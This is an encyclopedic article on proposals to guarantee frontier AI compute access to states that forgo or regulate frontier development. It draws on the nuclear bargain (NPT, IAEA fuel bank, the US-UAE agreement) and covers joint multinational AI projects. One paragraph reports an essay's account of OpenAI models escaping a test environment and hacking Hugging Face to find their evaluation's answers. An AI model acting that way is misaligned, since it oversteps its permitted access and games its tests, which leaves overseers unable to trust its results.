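# Proposals to guarantee AI compute access to states that forgo frontier development

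## The nuclear bargain that the proposals copy

Several writers on AI policy have proposed a bargain between states over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. One country makes a restraint pledge, a promise not to build such models or to build them only under agreed controls. In return, the supplier gives it an access guarantee, a promise that it can keep using such models or the hardware behind them. No government has yet concluded such a bargain. The proposals are modeled on the arrangement that has governed nuclear technology since the 1950s, under which most states renounced nuclear weapons and expected help with reactors.

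Both sides of the deal depend on compute, the computing power that AI models need, which comes mostly from specialised chips in large data centres. Developers use compute to train models and to run them. To train a model, they feed a very large body of text and other data through many thousands of chips for weeks or months, while software adjusts the billions of numbers inside the model, called model weights, until its output becomes useful. Running the finished model takes far less computing per request because the chips only apply the fixed weights to a user's question, though a popular service still fills whole data centres.

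Anyone who has a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model without asking permission. Most users of the leading models have only API access. They send requests over the internet to a model on the provider's computers, and the provider can end the service. So a promise of "access" might mean delivered chips, hours on somebody else's chips, API access or a copy of the weights. A supplier can withdraw some of these much more easily than others, and the same worry about withdrawal has recurred throughout the history of reactor fuel supply.

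### From Eisenhower's speech to the treaty

In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested its first thermonuclear device. The test alarmed Washington and, Sokolski (2024) argues in *The Curious Endurance of Atoms for Peace*, prompted the Atoms for Peace policy. The policy took its name from President Dwight Eisenhower's *Atoms for Peace Speech* (1953), given to the United Nations General Assembly four months later. Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers, including the Soviet Union, give part of their uranium and fissionable material to a new international agency. The agency would guard this "bank of fissionable material" and distribute it for medicine, agriculture and, above all, electricity in "the power-starved areas of the world".

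Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace plan asked the nuclear powers to shrink their stockpiles by contributing material, and it did not ask the receiving countries to renounce anything. He recommended the plan partly because it could start without a worldwide system of inspection, which the powers had no prospect of agreeing on. The exchange of access for restraint took shape only later, although AI writers now take it from Atoms for Peace, and one of their plans is called Chips for Peace.

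The United Nations approved the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in October 1956, and the agency began work in 1957, according to Milestone Documents' *Dwight D. Eisenhower*. Its founding statute leaned towards spreading nuclear technology. In *Updating the ‘Atoms for Peace’ bargain for the new nuclear age*, the nuclear policy analysts Richard Nephew and Matt Bowen (2025) point out that the statute lists making peaceful nuclear technology widely available as the agency's first task, but requires the agency to keep its help out of military programmes only "so far as it is able". France and China then tested their own bombs, and the crises of the early 1960s made governments more afraid of further spread. They negotiated the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and now has 191 members.

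Four of the treaty's eleven articles set out the exchange, according to the text published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. Under Article II, every state that had not exploded a nuclear device before 1967 undertakes not to receive, make or otherwise acquire one, and not to seek help in making one. Article III requires these states to accept safeguards, the inspections and accounting by which the IAEA checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The safeguards cover all nuclear material under the state's control, wherever it is. Article III also bars suppliers from sending nuclear material or specialised equipment to these states unless safeguards apply to it.

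In return, Article IV affirms an "inalienable right" to develop and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and all parties undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Parties "in a position to do so" must also help develop peaceful uses, especially in the non-nuclear states. No clause specifies a quantity, price or supplier, so it would be hard to prove that a government breached the treaty by declining to sell fuel to a particular customer. Article VI is similarly open-ended. It commits all parties, including the five recognised nuclear powers, to negotiate "in good faith" towards ending the arms race and towards disarmament, but sets no deadline.

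The non-nuclear states' side of the bargain is therefore more precise than the other. They made a specific promise that inspectors can check, and in return they received a right and an undertaking to cooperate. Article V, on civil nuclear explosions, comes closest to a supply contract. It specifies that the price should be as low as possible and exclude the cost of research, but no export trade developed from it.

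### A bank for reactor fuel

Article IV left open how to treat uranium enrichment, and this has been a problem for the treaty ever since. Less than one percent of natural uranium is the isotope that splits readily in a reactor, and most power reactors need fuel enriched to a few percent. This low-enriched uranium (LEU) can't be used in a bomb, but Harvey explains in *From Theory to Reality* that the plant that makes it can, with fairly small changes, produce weapons-grade uranium instead. The treaty does not forbid such plants, so a state can come very close to having bomb material without breaking the rules.

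Most countries with reactors buy their enriched uranium abroad from a small group of suppliers. Some have feared that a supplier might cut them off for political reasons, and Harvey notes that governments can also use this fear to justify building an enrichment plant at home. The reasoning was that if supply were guaranteed, an honest state would have little reason to pay for its own plant, and a dishonest one would lose its excuse. In 2003 the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, called for a system along these lines, and about a dozen proposals followed over the next four years.

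The proposal that became the IAEA LEU Bank began with private money. In 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation, offered $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett on condition that others put up $100 million. Rauf (2015), who coordinated the IAEA's work on fuel assurances from 2003 to 2012, lists the contributions that met the condition. The United States gave $49.5 million and the European Union €25 million, while Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) put in $10 million apiece and Norway added $5 million. The IAEA's board approved the bank in December 2010. Kazakhstan agreed to host it and to lease the building for one euro a year, but Kazakhstan and the IAEA took almost three and a half years to settle the host agreement, which they signed in August 2015.

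The IAEA owns the uranium and now stores it at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in the Kazakh city of Oskemen. The last shipments arrived in December 2019, thirteen years after Buffett's offer, and brought the stock to 90 tonnes, enough to fill the core of one typical 1,000-megawatt reactor or to refuel it three times. Rauf compared those three reloads with the more than 380 that the commercial market provided each year. The bank could keep one reactor running through a long dispute, which might be all that a newcomer with a single plant needs, but it could do little for a country with many reactors.

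A state that wants fuel must first try everything else. The IAEA's published terms describe the bank as a last resort and set five conditions:

- Exceptional circumstances have disrupted the supply of LEU to a nuclear power plant.
- The state cannot obtain LEU on the market, from another government or by any other means.
- The IAEA's latest safeguards report on the state found no diversion of declared nuclear material.
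- The IAEA's board has no safeguards problem concerning the state before it.
- The state has a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force, and that agreement will cover the uranium it receives.

The director general decides whether a request meets these criteria and keeps the board informed. The state then signs a supply agreement and pays the full cost of restocking, so the bank guarantees availability but does not subsidize the uranium. The bank holds uranium hexafluoride, which reactors cannot use until it is made into fuel. Ulba's staff prepare the cylinders, and a train takes them to a facility that can do this. A state whose supplier had also refused to make the fuel assemblies would still need to find another manufacturer. The recipient may use the uranium only for power-reactor fuel and may not enrich, reprocess or pass it on without the IAEA's consent.

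None of this obliges a state to give up enrichment. Some early supporters of a fuel bank wanted that condition, but many developing countries objected, as Horner recounts in *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan*. Under the document that the board approved in 2010, eligibility for the bank's LEU "shall not require giving up the right" to build or expand fuel-cycle plants at home. Even so, Argentina, Brazil, Ecuador, South Africa, Tunisia and Venezuela abstained. A Russian reserve at Angarsk in Siberia, which the IAEA can also call on, does not require states to give up enrichment either, according to the NTI, which started the LEU Bank. Harvey defends the open terms, arguing that a bank meant to coax states away from enrichment should not begin by antagonising them. The best-known nuclear access guarantee therefore contains no restraint pledge beyond the safeguards that NPT members must already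 accept.

The guarantee is untested. The Ulba plant reported that no state had requested fuel since the bank opened in December 2019, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*. The IAEA always expected requests to be rare, and their absence may only mean that the fuel market works. It is harder to tell whether the bank has led any government to forgo an enrichment plant. Harvey doubted that it could deter a state that wanted the technology for prestige or as a step towards a weapon.

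The organisers did take seriously one problem that affects any promise of this sort. Uranium suppliers often attach "flags", which require the buyer to get their consent before passing the material on. Some supplier states wanted to keep such rights over the bank's stock. The IAEA's staff objected because a reserve gives little protection against a supplier that can veto its use. Rauf urged the agency to buy only from sources that would accept the IAEA's conditions in place of their own. A British scheme, which the board approved in 2011, addresses the same problem by having supplier governments bind themselves in advance to grant export licences whenever the IAEA certifies that the customer has kept its obligations. Harvey concedes that no court could punish a government that broke this commitment, although the refusal would look plainly political.

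### The state that renounced enrichment

The United Arab Emirates (UAE), a donor to the bank, went further than the bank's rules require by giving up both enrichment and reprocessing, the extraction of plutonium from spent fuel. It did so in an agreement with the United States that was signed in May 2009 and took effect on 17 December, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United Arab Emirates Nuclear Program* (2009). This was a 123 agreement, named after the section of the Atomic Energy Act that requires one for significant nuclear exports. The UAE had announced in 2008 that it would rely on foreign fuel. Article 7 of the agreement, printed in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Agreement for Cooperation* (2009), made that policy a legal obligation, the first of its kind in an American agreement.

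The 30-year agreement allows American firms to sell the UAE reactors, fuel and technology, but not enrichment or reprocessing equipment. Washington also confirmed that the UAE's terms would be no less favourable than those it gives any other non-nuclear state in the Middle East. On fuel, the United States promises only that it "shall endeavor" to do what it feasibly can to keep deliveries dependable. The remedies are also unequal. If the UAE breaks Article 7, the United States may stop cooperating, demand its exports back (at fair market value) and end the agreement on 90 days' notice. Either side has these rights if the other breaches certain articles, but Article 4, which contains the fuel promise, is not one of them. If the United States broke that promise, the UAE would be left with consultation and negotiation. Stein (2009) observed in *U.S. – UAE Nuclear Cooperation* that the UAE had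 left itself exposed to interruptions in uranium supply.

Nephew and Bowen think the UAE accepted such terms largely to show that a country could run a big modern nuclear programme without the sensitive technologies. Few other states have shared that aim. Taiwan accepted similar limits, probably because it needs American goodwill against China. Jordan held back from accepting them, and Stein reports that a South Korean company had offered it reactors apparently without any such condition. Saudi Arabia indicated in 2008 that it would forgo enrichment. But on 22 June 2026 the United States announced that it had signed a nuclear agreement with the kingdom, and Nephew (2026), in *Parsing Trump’s Decision to (Maybe) Give Uranium Enrichment to Saudi Arabia*, treats Saudi enrichment as a possible result. If that happens, the UAE would have a strong case for reopening its own terms. Mintz and Sharp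 (2026), in *Balancing global uranium enrichment needs and proliferation risks*, see a contradiction between America's apparent tolerance of Saudi enrichment and its demand for zero enrichment in Iran.

### What the bargain produced

Far fewer countries have the bomb than governments feared in the 1950s and 1960s, and Nephew and Bowen give Atoms for Peace, the IAEA and the NPT some of the credit. They add that no state has developed nuclear weapons while a member of the treaty. That claim excludes North Korea, which built up its programme as a member, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Article X lets a party leave on three months' notice.

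The assistance also did damage. Western governments helped India, Iran, Pakistan, Israel and others start their nuclear programmes, as the Hoover Institution notes. Engineers who learned to run a research reactor and handle its spent fuel gained much of the knowledge a weapons programme needs. The usual example is India, which in 1974 exploded a device containing plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research. India had never joined the NPT, so its case is stronger evidence against supplying technology before a binding pledge and inspections are in place than against the treaty's own exchange. Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, and a co-author count faster proliferation in some countries and a hardening of Cold War divisions among the unintended effects of Atoms for Peace.

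Nephew and Bowen still find the bargain sensible, but they think the American offer has become much less attractive. Reactors turned out to be expensive and accidents frightened the public, so what the non-nuclear states had received was worth less. Russia and China now offer easier financing, and customers who dislike American conditions can go to them. Nephew and Bowen would therefore improve the offer with American loans for up to 85 percent of the cost of a limited number of reactors, and with fuel export licences that last for decades instead of a new one for each refuelling. They also want the United States, Britain and France to pledge enrichment and reprocessing services, at market rates, to any country that legally binds itself not to host such plants. The LEU Bank's founders declined to make supply conditional on that kind of commitment. Nephew and Bowen warn that persuading a country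 to abandon its ambitions in this way might work only before it has built something that would be hard to give up.

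## Proposals to exchange access for restraint

Nephew and Bowen's warning that a pledge may work only before a country has built something hard to give up applies well to AI, since very few countries have a frontier programme today. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. Cullen O'Keefe and Haydn Belfield have gone further, sketching what governments would promise each other and what they would get in return.

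### Why a state might agree

Most governments would give up little by promising not to build frontier AI. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) estimated that if past trends continued, a leading training run in 2030 would need tens of millions of chips, five gigawatts of electricity and hundreds of billions of dollars in investment. Few countries could raise that much money. The United States has about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's large AI clusters and China has about 15 percent, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026). Yet almost every country could use the finished models in its hospitals, tax offices and firms. A government could therefore gain access to models it wants by forgoing frontier development that it was unlikely to achieve.

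Suppliers would also gain. Someone could use a carelessly built model to attack computer systems or design a pathogen anywhere in the world, so countries share an interest in common safety standards. But each country may still prefer to ignore the standards, especially if it fears that they will hold back its industry. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) suggest that making access to AI conditional on compliance could change that preference, in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). The suppliers are well placed to make this offer because they have few competitors. Belfield points out that each item on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of nuclear exporters, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in making an AI chip have between one and three.

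### Chips for Peace

In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposed that the United States and its democratic allies form a club whose members would commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits, and working together to keep high-risk systems out of non-members' hands. O'Keefe presents these commitments as a package, in which the shared benefits compensate members for the burden of regulation and the controls on non-members stop them from undercutting members.

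The regulation would cover only risks of global catastrophe. Developers would test each model for dangerous capabilities before release, and a model without them would fall outside the scheme. If a model proved seriously dangerous in testing, common rules would determine whether and how the developer could release it. Governments would find the relevant developers by watching which companies use the most cloud computing. A central organisation would write the standards, but each member would enact them in its own law, because O'Keefe doubts that states would let an international body regulate their AI companies directly. Experts from the organisation and from other members would check that the law was working.

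The countries that stand to gain most from frontier AI would have to fund the benefits, which would go especially to members in the Global South. O'Keefe says recipients could choose from subsidised access to finished models, help adapting models to local needs, reserved computing capacity for running them, training and institution-building at home, and cash. Likely recipients would help write the terms from the start. But O'Keefe gives no amounts and concedes that funding has been a persistent problem in arms control. Foreign aid is not an encouraging precedent. Dennis and colleagues note that only five of 31 wealthy countries exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7 percent of national income in 2023.

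A member that broke the rules would risk being expelled and losing access to frontier hardware and software. O'Keefe worries about a state that collects chips or model weights and then leaves, and therefore wants benefits that are useful to recipients but hard to keep after leaving. However, a supplier that can take benefits back from a state that cheats can also take them back from one that complies. The threat of expulsion would also do little to discipline the United States, because the club's leverage comes from American and allied chips and it could hardly expel its main supplier. The UAE's nuclear agreement has the same imbalance.

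### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, wrote a more detailed plan in September 2024 and posted it in July 2025. An International AI Agency would develop safeguards for frontier AI and monitor whether countries followed them. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, the participating countries would export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states that the agency had found compliant. A state that failed could buy again after putting things right. Ordinary electronics would be unaffected, since these chips make up less than one percent even of high-end chips. Belfield sets out four phases:

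1. Manufacturers give every advanced AI chip a unique identity, and sellers report each transfer to a registry. Reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to begin.
2. Each holder becomes responsible for the chips in its custody, and auditors make random checks for any that have gone missing.
3. Manufacturers build in security features. For example, a chip could show roughly where it is by how fast it answers a coded signal, or it could stop working unless an outside party kept renewing its approval.
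4. Participating states withhold the chips from countries that stay outside the agency's regime.

In the first three phases, suppliers would only tighten their existing export controls. The exchange begins in the fourth, when a compliant state would receive permission to buy but no promise of delivery. This resembles Article III of the NPT, which bars exports to states without safeguards, more than Article IV, which offers help. O'Keefe's plan includes actual benefits but does not specify their size, while Belfield's has clearer conditions and offers less.

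Both plans mostly require members to regulate frontier development, not to give it up. A member could still train frontier models if it followed the common rules, much as an NPT member may run an enrichment plant under inspection. Neither plan requires the kind of promise the UAE made. A country with no frontier developers would give up little by joining, since it would mainly have to pass laws for an industry it does not have.

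### A halt for all parties

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit organisation, has drafted an agreement that would require countries to stop frontier development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt until developers know how to build superintelligence safely. It defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

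The proposal would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Companies have already trained models above the upper limit. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations. People could keep using existing models. Owners of any cluster larger than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move it to a monitored facility.

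Countries that stayed out would face export controls on AI chips and the equipment used to make them. If one of them tried to build superintelligence, the parties could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, carry out cyber or military attacks on the facilities, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft. Scher and colleagues mention access to AI infrastructure "for allowed use" as one inducement to join, but only in passing. They expect countries to join mainly because of fear of superintelligence and pressure from the two great powers.

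Under this plan, a country that joined would not fall further behind the leaders in new models, because the leaders would have stopped too. But the terms are much stricter than anything in O'Keefe's or Belfield's plan. A state would have to give 12 months' notice before leaving, compared with three under the NPT, and cooperate while the other members made sure that it could not pursue superintelligence afterwards. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for this does not yet exist.

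### Sharing and the race to build

O'Keefe and Belfield's proposal leaves some countries free to continue at the frontier, so it matters how shared access would affect competition among them. Dennis and colleagues argue that sharing could make a race less intense by making it less harmful to lose. A state that trusts a promise of useful technology and part of the profits has less reason to gamble on a hurried programme of its own.

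Sharing could also undermine restraint. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states competing to deploy a technology that could harm them both. If hostility is moderate, or the lagging state is weak, that state leaves the technology alone unless it catches up, so closing the gap by any means makes a disaster more likely. If hostility is intense and the lagging state is fairly close behind, it is already willing to cut corners, and catching up reduces the shared risk. Dennis and colleagues apply work of this kind to benefit sharing, and warn that technology transfers could draw a state into a race it would otherwise have avoided. Sharing chips and technical knowledge probably carries more of this danger than sharing cash.

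*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, models a bargain in which the leading state shares an older discovery each time it makes a new one, and the other state does no research. The gap between them stays the same, so the second state can always threaten to resume racing if the leader stops sharing. A promise to pay the second state money instead is often less credible, because the gap grows until the leader no longer fears a race and has no reason to keep paying. The second state can foresee this and may refuse the deal at the outset.

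Stafford and Trager mention API access as another way to compensate a state without teaching it how the technology works. The same reasoning seems to apply to API access, which is a problem for an access guarantee because API access is also among the safest things a supplier can offer. They also find that when the stakes are high, the gap between the leader and the state behind it must be neither too large nor too small, because a leader that is far ahead need not share anything and a state close behind would rather race.

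Whether a state gains by pledging to forgo frontier development depends on how likely the supplier is to keep its promise of access. Suppose, using invented numbers, that for a state with no realistic programme of its own, a kept promise is worth 100, a broken one −40, and not pledging 0. If *p* is the chance that the supplier keeps its promise, the pledge is worth 100*p* − 40(1 − *p*), or 140*p* − 40. The state gains by pledging if *p* is more than 40/140, or about 29 percent.

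Suppose the state could run a frontier programme that costs 30 and yields 200 if it succeeds. With a 50 percent chance of success, the programme is worth 0.5 × 200 − 30 = 70. The pledge is worth 140*p* − 40, where *p* is the probability the state assigns to the promise being kept. The pledge is therefore worth as much as the programme only if *p* is at least 79 percent.

| Chance that the state's own programme succeeds | Value of the programme | Confidence in the promise needed |
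|---|---|---|
| 15% or less | 0 or less | 29% |
| 25% | 20 | 43% |
| 50% | 70 | 79% |
| 65% | 100 | 100% |

The states whose restraint matters most need the firmest guarantee, and at this level of access no guarantee would be enough for a state with more than a 65 percent chance of success. If the supplier offered access worth 150, the state with a 50 percent chance would need only 58 percent confidence in the guarantee. The supplier could instead deny chips to states that refuse to pledge. If this cut the state's chance of success from 50 to 25 percent, the confidence needed would fall to 43 percent, but the state would be worse off than before it received any offer. The example leaves out prestige and military fears, which would make many states harder to persuade. It also assumes that a state cannot restart its programme after a cut-off; a state that could would have less to lose by pledging.

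### Objections and replies

It is hard to specify what a state would be giving up in such an exchange. Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, but AI "lacks an obvious 'weapons-grade' equivalent", as Hatz and a co-author put it, and it is very difficult to verify that an advanced system is safe. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that even one old nuclear bomb transforms a country's position, whereas the strategic value of AI rises gradually with its performance. It adds that AI has no ingredient that suppliers can withhold as they can enriched uranium, because smugglers move chips, programmers find more efficient methods, and anyone can copy a published model.

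Hatz and the co-author suggest setting the limit by what a system can do. Under "if-then commitments", developers could continue until tests revealed a dangerous capability that the parties had named in advance. Agreed restrictions would then apply. O'Keefe's tests before release would work similarly. But developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, so Belfield, like several governments, would use the amount of computing as a rough early warning. That measure goes out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, and they would restrict some AI research for this reason. Negotiators could set a workable limit, but they would have to keep revising it, and each revision would change what states had promised.

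The evidence on whether suppliers can withhold chips is mixed. Belfield judged in 2024 that smuggling was relatively small. Gomes reports that US prosecutors later broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about eight months. That amount is serious, but far less than the billions of dollars a frontier cluster costs. Withholding chips could probably keep most states from the frontier for some years, but it would do much less to stop them from running models others have published.

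Many governments would resent a deal that fixed a hierarchy of states. Dennis and colleagues observe that the NPT's division between nuclear and non-nuclear states has become more contentious, and describe how AI suppliers could exploit a similar division. A supplier could restrict technology that would otherwise have spread through trade, then offer to relax the restriction in return for concessions. Or it could share its models generously until a country's public services depended on them, then threaten to withdraw access. Belfield expects that big chip importers such as the UAE and Saudi Arabia might object to new limits. He replies that export controls already divide the world, and that the Secure Chips Agreement would at least give excluded countries, including China, a way back in. This is a fair answer as long as the controls stay strict, but if suppliers relax them anyway, countries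 have less reason to accept conditions.

O'Keefe admits that a successful Chinese chip industry would give states another supplier and seriously weaken Chips for Peace unless China joined, but leaves open whether China should join. Belfield thinks an agency made up of American allies is more likely.

States may also get access through the market without any bargain. Dennis and colleagues found in January 2025 that people in most countries could already use ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Gomes cites a drop of more than 280-fold in under two years in the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. A government that can buy the access it needs has little reason to promise restraint in exchange.

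Cost is one reason a state might want guaranteed access instead of buying it as an ordinary customer, though this reason is weakening. Dennis and colleagues calculated that moderate use of a leading model cost about $18 a month, equal to 9 percent of monthly GDP per person in India and 17 percent in Ethiopia. Gomes gives a better reason: a country that uses a cheap API still depends on a foreign provider, however little it pays. An ordinary customer has no assurance that a foreign government will allow the service to continue, and in June 2026 Washington briefly cut off users abroad from leading American models. Protection against such cutoffs is the main reason a guarantee would be worth accepting restraint for, so its value depends on whether it would hold during one.

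### American chip allowances

The closest any government has come to these proposals is a rule the US Commerce Department issued in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close partners could buy advanced AI chips almost freely, while China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes remained largely shut out. Most of the rest received a national allowance of roughly 50,000 leading chips through 2027, with exceptions for small orders and approved data-centre operators. A government could double its allowance by aligning its export controls and technology security with those of the United States. The department also placed conditions on exports of advanced model weights.

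These terms traded access for cooperation, but each allowance only limited how much a country could buy. Nobody promised to sell a country its full quota, and countries did not have to forgo frontier development to get a larger one.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule, two days before companies had to comply with its main requirements. It said the rule burdened American firms and harmed relations with dozens of countries by placing them in a second tier, so the supplier country was itself objecting to the hierarchy.

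As of late 2026, no new system of national allowances appears to have replaced the rule. The US Commerce Department still controls exports of advanced chips through licences, which it can grant, refuse or attach conditions to. The US government has also negotiated large chip sales with individual governments, including the UAE's, and the conditions it has announced concern security and investment. Dennis and colleagues list the UAE among the countries whose companies are pursuing frontier AI, so it has been able to buy chips without a pledge like the one it made to get reactors, when it renounced uranium enrichment.

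## Proposals for a joint frontier project with shared access

A state that agrees to forgo frontier development in return for access depends on another country keeping its promise. Several writers propose instead that states develop frontier AI together in one institution and share what it produces. Members would receive the models as part-owners and, in most versions, have some say in how the institution builds them.

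These proposals differ most in whether the joint project would replace all other frontier development or add one more developer. Members of a project that replaced the others would give up their own frontier programmes, much as they would under a restraint pledge, whereas an additional project would not require anyone to give up anything.

### One project in place of all others

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed the most complete replacement. AGI, artificial general intelligence, loosely means AI that outperforms people at most valuable work. MAGIC would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Countries that signed its treaty would prohibit all other training runs above a set size. The suggested limit is 10²⁴ operations, which MIRI later chose for its general halt. Cloud companies would enforce the ban at first, because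 they already track the size of their customers' jobs. Later, members would also keep a directory of chips and refuse to export them to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. Narrow systems, such as those for reading medical scans, would be unaffected.

MAGIC's staff would first try to build models that they could prove safe and that were about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. They would attempt stronger models only after succeeding. If the proof failed, they would stop and wait. They would work in separate compartments on machines cut off from the internet.

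Members would first receive scientific results, such as new medicines or extensions of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. This information costs almost nothing to share, so every member could have it. If MAGIC later built general-purpose systems that it judged safe, members could deploy them and would have to divide the profits, though Hausenloy and colleagues give no formula. In a footnote, they also suggest a "compute bank", which would let people use computing power remotely while its operators monitored their use.

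These benefits are less secure than they sound. Hausenloy and colleagues want many countries to join the ban but few to take part in the most advanced research, because every extra participant is a security risk. Most members would give up development and receive whatever MAGIC decided to release, and a dissatisfied member would have no other supplier. In *Taking control* (2023), a related version of the plan, world leaders and AI experts would decide when innovation was safe enough to go ahead. The main attraction for a weaker state is that the ban would also bind the United States and China, whereas O'Keefe's and Belfield's exchanges would let the leading states continue frontier development.

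Belfield proposes building a monopoly gradually, and without China. Under his plan, the United States, allied democracies and the main AI and chip companies would form a partnership and order the next generation of chips in advance. They would build one pilot cluster and train a frontier model on it. If that went well, they would build a bigger cluster every year or two. Eventually manufacturers would sell their best chips to the partnership first, or exclusively, so private and national developers would have to join or settle for smaller models. The partnership would pass its older chips on to licensed bodies in member states.

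Belfield describes two ways of giving members access to the models. Users in every member state could have API access to a central service, or the partnership could send the model weights to a licensed company or agency in each country, which would adapt the model and offer it there. He compares the second option to a central enrichment plant that ships low-enriched uranium to power stations, with inspectors checking that nobody diverts or copies the product. Belfield presents the choice mainly as one between security and efficiency, but it also determines how reliable a member's access is, because only a national body that held the weights could keep the model running through a dispute with the partnership.

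### A new developer for the middle powers

Other plans are meant for middle powers, countries with substantial economic or diplomatic weight that do not lead in frontier AI. These countries would contribute money, chips and researchers to reach the frontier together, and would not have to pledge restraint in developing AI.

Several European plans take the name "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory that European governments built together because accelerators had become too expensive for small countries. In *Building CERN for AI*, Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) estimate that such an institution would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years. European states and trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada would be the first members, and member countries would jointly keep ultimate control. Other countries could join later in tiers that protect sensitive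 technology. Some programmes would be open to universities and companies, while in-house teams would handle research that needed more security. The institution would earn part of its income by licensing technology and renting out computing capacity.

The European Union's existing AI Factories are far too small for a joint frontier project. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* web edition notes that each can spend at most €400 million on computing, enough for about 5,000 leading chips, when companies such as OpenAI were building clusters of more than 100,000. The European Commission has since announced a research initiative called RAISE, which the Centre's *RAISE the bar* says could become the research hub of a CERN for AI if well designed. But *The European Commission is playing with words*, an article in Science|Business, argues that the Commission's efforts fall far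 short of what Europe needs.

In November 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry et al., 2025), a broader plan for a partnership with a few core sites and pooled computing, researchers and data. The paper argues that without such a partnership, middle powers must either depend on American or Chinese models or fall behind by using less AI. It projects that the cost of a leading training run will rise from $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and the cost of a leading cluster from $3 billion to almost $21 billion.

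Abecassis and colleagues propose giving members "guaranteed, cheap access" but leave the terms to the founders, who could license the models, run them centrally or release them openly. A member's rights might grow with its contribution. Abecassis and colleagues argue that a group of governments with different interests would find it harder to withhold a model than a single government would. They are also hopeful about recruitment because 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That count includes people who now work for American companies and would have to be persuaded to leave.

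In August 2026, after the US government briefly cut off foreign users in June, Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey made a further argument for such a partnership in *Access is Not Safety*, published by Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre. The essay recounts how OpenAI models escaped from a test environment in July and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face to look for the answers to their own evaluation. Even a customer with perfectly reliable access has no say in how a foreign developer trains or contains its models. A partnership would give its members that say, although the essay concedes that the partnership would not favour safety "by default".

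Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, has estimated what it would take to match the American companies. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, arrives at about $500 billion over four years. He calls the figures rough guesses, and the main items add up to between $486 billion and $511 billion:

| Item | Cost in billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips and the data centres for them | 275–300 |
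| Energy subsidies, payments to host regions and other measures to keep public support | 80 |
| Staff, including compensation for shares they would forfeit | 65 |
| Renting or taking over existing computers at the start | 25 |
| Buying out existing AI companies | 25 |
| Energy and grid improvements | 13 |
| Use of foreign AI coding agents in the first 18 months | 3 |

The European Union, Canada and Australia would probably form the first coalition. Leicht doubts that Britain, Japan and South Korea would risk their relations with Washington by joining at the start. Members would commit most of their money irrevocably, and the project would operate like a private AI company. Other countries could get guaranteed access at a tier below membership, without full voting rights, in exchange for money rather than for forgoing frontier development. Leicht does not expect any of this to happen and would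 first try to secure access to American models through deals with the companies that develop them.

### Access as a reward for joining

The proposal by Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* comes closer to the nuclear bargain. Their Frontier AI Collaborative, an international partnership of governments and companies, would develop frontier systems or buy access to existing ones, and distribute them to countries that the market serves badly. They name the IAEA's fuel bank and Gavi, which funds vaccines for poorer countries, among its models.

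More speculatively, they suggest offering membership and safe technology to countries that join a governance regime, for instance by regulating AI more strictly or restricting its military use. Recipients would have to commit to more than they do under the LEU Bank, which states can use without giving up enrichment.

The Collaborative would also distribute something more dangerous than reactor fuel, since a general-purpose model that is good at finding weaknesses in software can help attackers as well as defenders. Ho and colleagues would therefore consider excluding states likely to misuse the technology. They also doubt that access alone would help poorer countries much, since many would need training, infrastructure and local businesses to use it.

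### Secrecy and the host country

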